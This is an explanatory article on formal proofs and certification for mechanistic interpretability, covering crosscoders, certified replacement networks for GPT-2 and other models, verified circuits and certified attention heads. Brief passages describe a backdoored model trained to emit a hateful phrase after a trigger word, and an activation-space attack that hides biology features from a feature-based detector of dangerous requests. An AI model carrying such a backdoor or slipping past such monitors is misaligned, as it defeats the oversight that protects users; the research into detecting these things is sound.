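Shorter proofs used more of the explanation but generally gave worse bounds. Gross and colleagues compare this to compression, in which a shorter description usually loses more detail. Among proofs of the same kind, however, the bounds tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it could attend to. One pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the table with this pattern causes only a small error.

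Proving that the error is small without calculating the table is difficult. The table is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them is one of the computationally heavy steps that a shorter proof is meant to avoid. The team therefore split each matrix into its main pattern and a remainder. The remainders were small and looked like random noise, but a proof has to cover the case where they reinforce one another when the matrices are multiplied. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound vacuous.

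A sum of 10,000 numbers, each either 0.01 or −0.01, has the same difficulty. The total is usually around 1 or less in size if the signs are random, and 100 if they are all the same. A proof that uses only the size of each number has to allow for 100. Adding up all the numbers would give the true total, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues call such remainders structureless because they contain no known pattern that a short proof could use. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why these errors don't build up across the layers of a network.

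They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what is typical. An estimate that treats the signs as random would give a total of about 1. This may well be right, but it is not a proof, because training could have lined up the signs in a way nobody has noticed.

### From hand-written proofs to features

Other researchers have applied compact proofs to harder tasks. Yip and colleagues studied addition modulo a fixed number and explained the network's MLP layer as a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by a sum. Wu and colleagues studied group operations, a broader class that includes combining two rearrangements of a set of objects into a third. Both teams obtained non-vacuous bounds. For group operations, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length.

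Someone still had to write a new proof for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general method that uses a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. For each input, the crosscoder produces a vector u of feature strengths, most of which are zero. A separate matrix for each layer turns u into an approximation of that layer's activation.

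Let aᵢ be the true activation after layer i, rᵢ its approximation and fᵢ the function that the layer computes, so that aᵢ = fᵢ(aᵢ₋₁). The distance between aᵢ and rᵢ cannot be greater than the length of a detour through fᵢ(rᵢ₋₁):

‖aᵢ − rᵢ‖ ≤ ‖fᵢ(aᵢ₋₁) − fᵢ(rᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖fᵢ(rᵢ₋₁) − rᵢ‖

The first term on the right compares what the layer does to the true activation and to its approximation. If the layer can make a difference at most K times as large, this term is at most K times the previous error. The second term is the layer's own error, which would be there even if the previous approximation were perfect. Writing eᵢ for the limit on the total error and sᵢ for the limit on the layer's own error, we get

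eᵢ = K · eᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ

If the error starts at 0 and each layer contributes 0.01, the error bound after twelve layers is 40.95 with K = 2 and 0.12 with K = 1. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so the simplest general bound on K is 1 plus a bound for the added part. This sum is at least 1 and may be much higher.

Interactions between features cause part of the layer's own error. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one feature and −2 from another. Its output is max(0, 3 − 2) = 1, but if we treat the features separately and add the results, we get 3 + 0 = 3. The proposed proof keeps only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the total size of the others as a possible error. Here it would give 3 with an error of up to 2.

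The team tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounted on average for only 30% of the total effect on a neuron, so the error was large. Penalizing the other features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. A stronger penalty raised it to 92% but also increased the reconstruction error by about 25%.

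The bounds were vacuous for the whole model, though not for single MLP layers. The team has also not worked out a full proof for attention layers or for layer normalization, which rescales the activations. Even a complete proof would cover only the inputs in a given dataset, since it needs a vector u for each one, though it could be shorter than a record of running the model on that dataset.

The interaction measure may still be useful for finding unusual behaviour. The team examined a model secretly trained to repeat a hateful phrase after a trigger word. The trigger and part of the phrase caused unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour.

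### Certifying replacement networks

Researchers often explain a language model's behaviour by studying a replacement network, a sparser and more readable network trained to stand in for part of the model. One kind, the transcoder, imitates an MLP layer. Another, the sparse autoencoder, turns an activation into a few active features and then reconstructs the activation from them. If the replacement is inaccurate, its features may describe a calculation that the model does not perform.

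Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on this inaccuracy. For an MLP layer, a transcoder T and a set H of activations, they look for the smallest δ for which they can prove that

‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖ ≤ δ for every h in H

Here ‖ ‖ stands for the largest difference in any single entry. For a sparse autoencoder, the activation h takes the place of MLP(h).

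To construct H, they replace words in a sentence with synonyms, record the resulting activations at one later word and take the smallest box that contains them all. This box also includes many activations that no actual sentence produces. A verifier then bounds the difference between the layer and its replacement, much as in differential verification of two networks. A separate attack searches the box for the largest difference it can find. The true maximum lies between the attack's result and the verifier's bound.

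For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the verified limit was typically below 1. It rose in later layers, but so did the differences that the attacks found, so the verifier's imprecision was not the only cause of the rise. Ladner and Althoff found the same trend in four other language models. Scale may explain part of the trend, because activations tend to be larger in later layers and a given difference matters less when they are.

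They also retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 with a loss that penalizes the size of the set of possible errors over a whole box. This lowered the typical verified limit by about 90%, to around 50. The autoencoder also became more readable, averaging 14 active features per input instead of 74, but it reconstructed unaltered inputs slightly less accurately.

The improvement depended on the size of the boxes. In an experiment with boxes of a fixed size, the same kind of training reduced the typical limit from 320 to 95 for boxes with a radius of 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 for a radius of 0.01.

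Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20 throughout a box. In an attack on the model Gemma 2 2B, Ladner and Althoff started from a sentence about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment. Within the set of activations built from synonym replacements, they found a point at which all the features related to biology had dropped out of the top eight. Someone who relied on those features to detect dangerous requests would have missed this one. But they found the point by searching over activations, so there may be no sentence that produces it.

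### Why separate checks do not make a chain

Ladner and Althoff check each layer over its own box. To combine these checks into a proof about the whole model, they would have to show that each layer sends every activation in its box into the next layer's box. Suppose the proof for one layer shows that inputs from −1 to 1 give outputs between −3 and 3, but the next layer's proof covers only inputs from −2 to 2. If the first layer outputs 2.5, the second proof does not apply. Necula's table for GCC has to meet the same requirement, since each row must lead to states that satisfy the equalities of another row.

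One could enlarge the second box, but that would also widen the range of its outputs, and the next box might then have to grow. More computation can sometimes narrow the ranges instead. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are currently about five times too small for such a chain. The chain must also cover the attention layers between the MLP layers, and existing methods often give very loose bounds for them.

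Fitting boxes would not be enough to use the replacement networks as the source for the whole model. Each check runs a replacement network on the original model's activations. If every layer were replaced, each replacement's input would also include the errors of the earlier ones. The recursion for crosscoders would then apply, with δ as each layer's own error.

The proof does not cover the labels that people read. Another language model usually writes each feature's label from inputs that activate that feature. A certificate can show that a replacement network computes nearly the same numbers as the layer, but not that a feature labelled "mold growth" responds only to mold. The replacement network might also lack a feature for something dangerous that the model represents.

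### Circuits that hold over a region

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test this by fixing the other parts at constant values, such as zero, and checking whether the output stays nearly the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the output to stay nearly the same for every input in a region around the chosen images. Their verifier runs the circuit and the full network side by side on the same input and bounds the difference between their outputs. The search starts with the full network and tests components one at a time, removing each only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

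They compared this with a search that tested only sampled inputs:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
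| Views from taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sizes are in neurons for the digits and in convolutional filters for the others. A convolutional filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. The sampled searches took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits they found did not hold over the whole region. The proved circuits all held there and were only slightly larger.

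A circuit may also contain parts that it does not need. Suppose a network outputs y and a circuit computes it as y xor x xor x, where "xor" is the exclusive or. Removing either x alone gives the wrong answer, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps both, even though removing both would leave y, which is correct. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search leaves no unneeded parts if adding parts to a valid circuit always leaves it valid, and they describe a way of checking circuits that has this property under certain conditions.

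These were small image classifiers, and the proofs apply only near the chosen images. A circuit is still a network, so someone has to work out what it does before it can serve as a readable source.

### Certified statements about attention

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention heads, the separate attention calculations within a layer. For example, it proves that a given head attends most to the same word throughout a small region around an input.

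It helps to use the fact that attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose a verifier has found these ranges for the weights of three words:

- first word: 0.5 to 0.7
- second word: 0.3 to 0.5
- third word: 0.2 to 0.4.

From the ranges alone, the first two words could both have a weight of 0.5. But the third word has at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.8 for the first two. Since the first has at least 0.5, the second has at most 0.3. The first word must therefore receive the most attention.

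Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 as responding to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences. For a very small region, they could certify which word the first head attended to most in every sentence, but could do so for the second head in only one. When they doubled the size of the region, they could still certify the first head in 95% of the sentences, but the second in none. So two heads with the same description can differ greatly in how stable their behaviour is.

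However, the regions were tiny. According to the team's calibration, changing one word to its nearest neighbour would move the input at least 14 times as far as the largest changes in this experiment, so the certificates cover no other sentence. They show how sensitive a head is to small changes in the numbers that represent the words.

The certificates for the first layer are proofs, but those for later layers rely partly on an error estimate from samples. Zhang and colleagues multiply this estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 cases. This is good evidence that the results are right, but the samples could still have missed an error larger than the safety factor allows for.

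### Is the proof, the explanation or the network at fault?

A bound can be weak because the proof technique is poor, because the explanation leaves out too much, or because the network does not have the property. Attacks help distinguish these cases. If an attack finds a difference of 30 between a layer and its replacement, no technique can prove a limit of 10. If the largest difference that attacks find is far below the verified limit, a better verifier might prove a lower one.

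Both problems occur in language models. For an autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the attacks typically found differences of about 0.06 when one word changed, and the verified limit was 0.23. When the whole sentence was rephrased, the figures were 0.19 and 1.9. This autoencoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 strongest for each input. In the larger boxes, the verifier could rule almost no feature in or out of those 32, so it had to allow for a huge number of combinations.

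Better techniques can therefore help, as the averaging step did for the networks that find the largest number. But they cannot make up for an inaccurate explanation, and the attacks confirmed that the replacement networks were inaccurate in the later layers of GPT-2. GPT-2 itself is also unstable. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of the sentences tested. A faithful explanation should change in those cases too, so trying to prove that the same features always stay active would mean trying to prove something false.

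Training the explanation can make it easier to verify, as it did for the crosscoder and the autoencoder, and leaves the language model and its abilities unchanged. But the training has to reward the right property. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement network could have the same harmless features active for every input. Those features would be perfectly stable but would give no information about the model, so they also require a small δ.

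The autoencoder's design also affects the bounds. Ladner and Althoff obtained tighter bounds for GPT-2 autoencoders that use the simple ReLU function than for ones that keep a fixed number of features or switch features on abruptly at a threshold. Developers could take this into account before they train a replacement network.

They could also train the language model itself to be easier to verify. If its layers magnified errors less, K would be smaller, and if its weights contained less noise, a proof would need fewer worst-case assumptions. But this produces a different model, which may be less capable, and developers would have to test it again. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining the parts of a model that break the chain of boxes, but so far they have retrained only the replacement networks.
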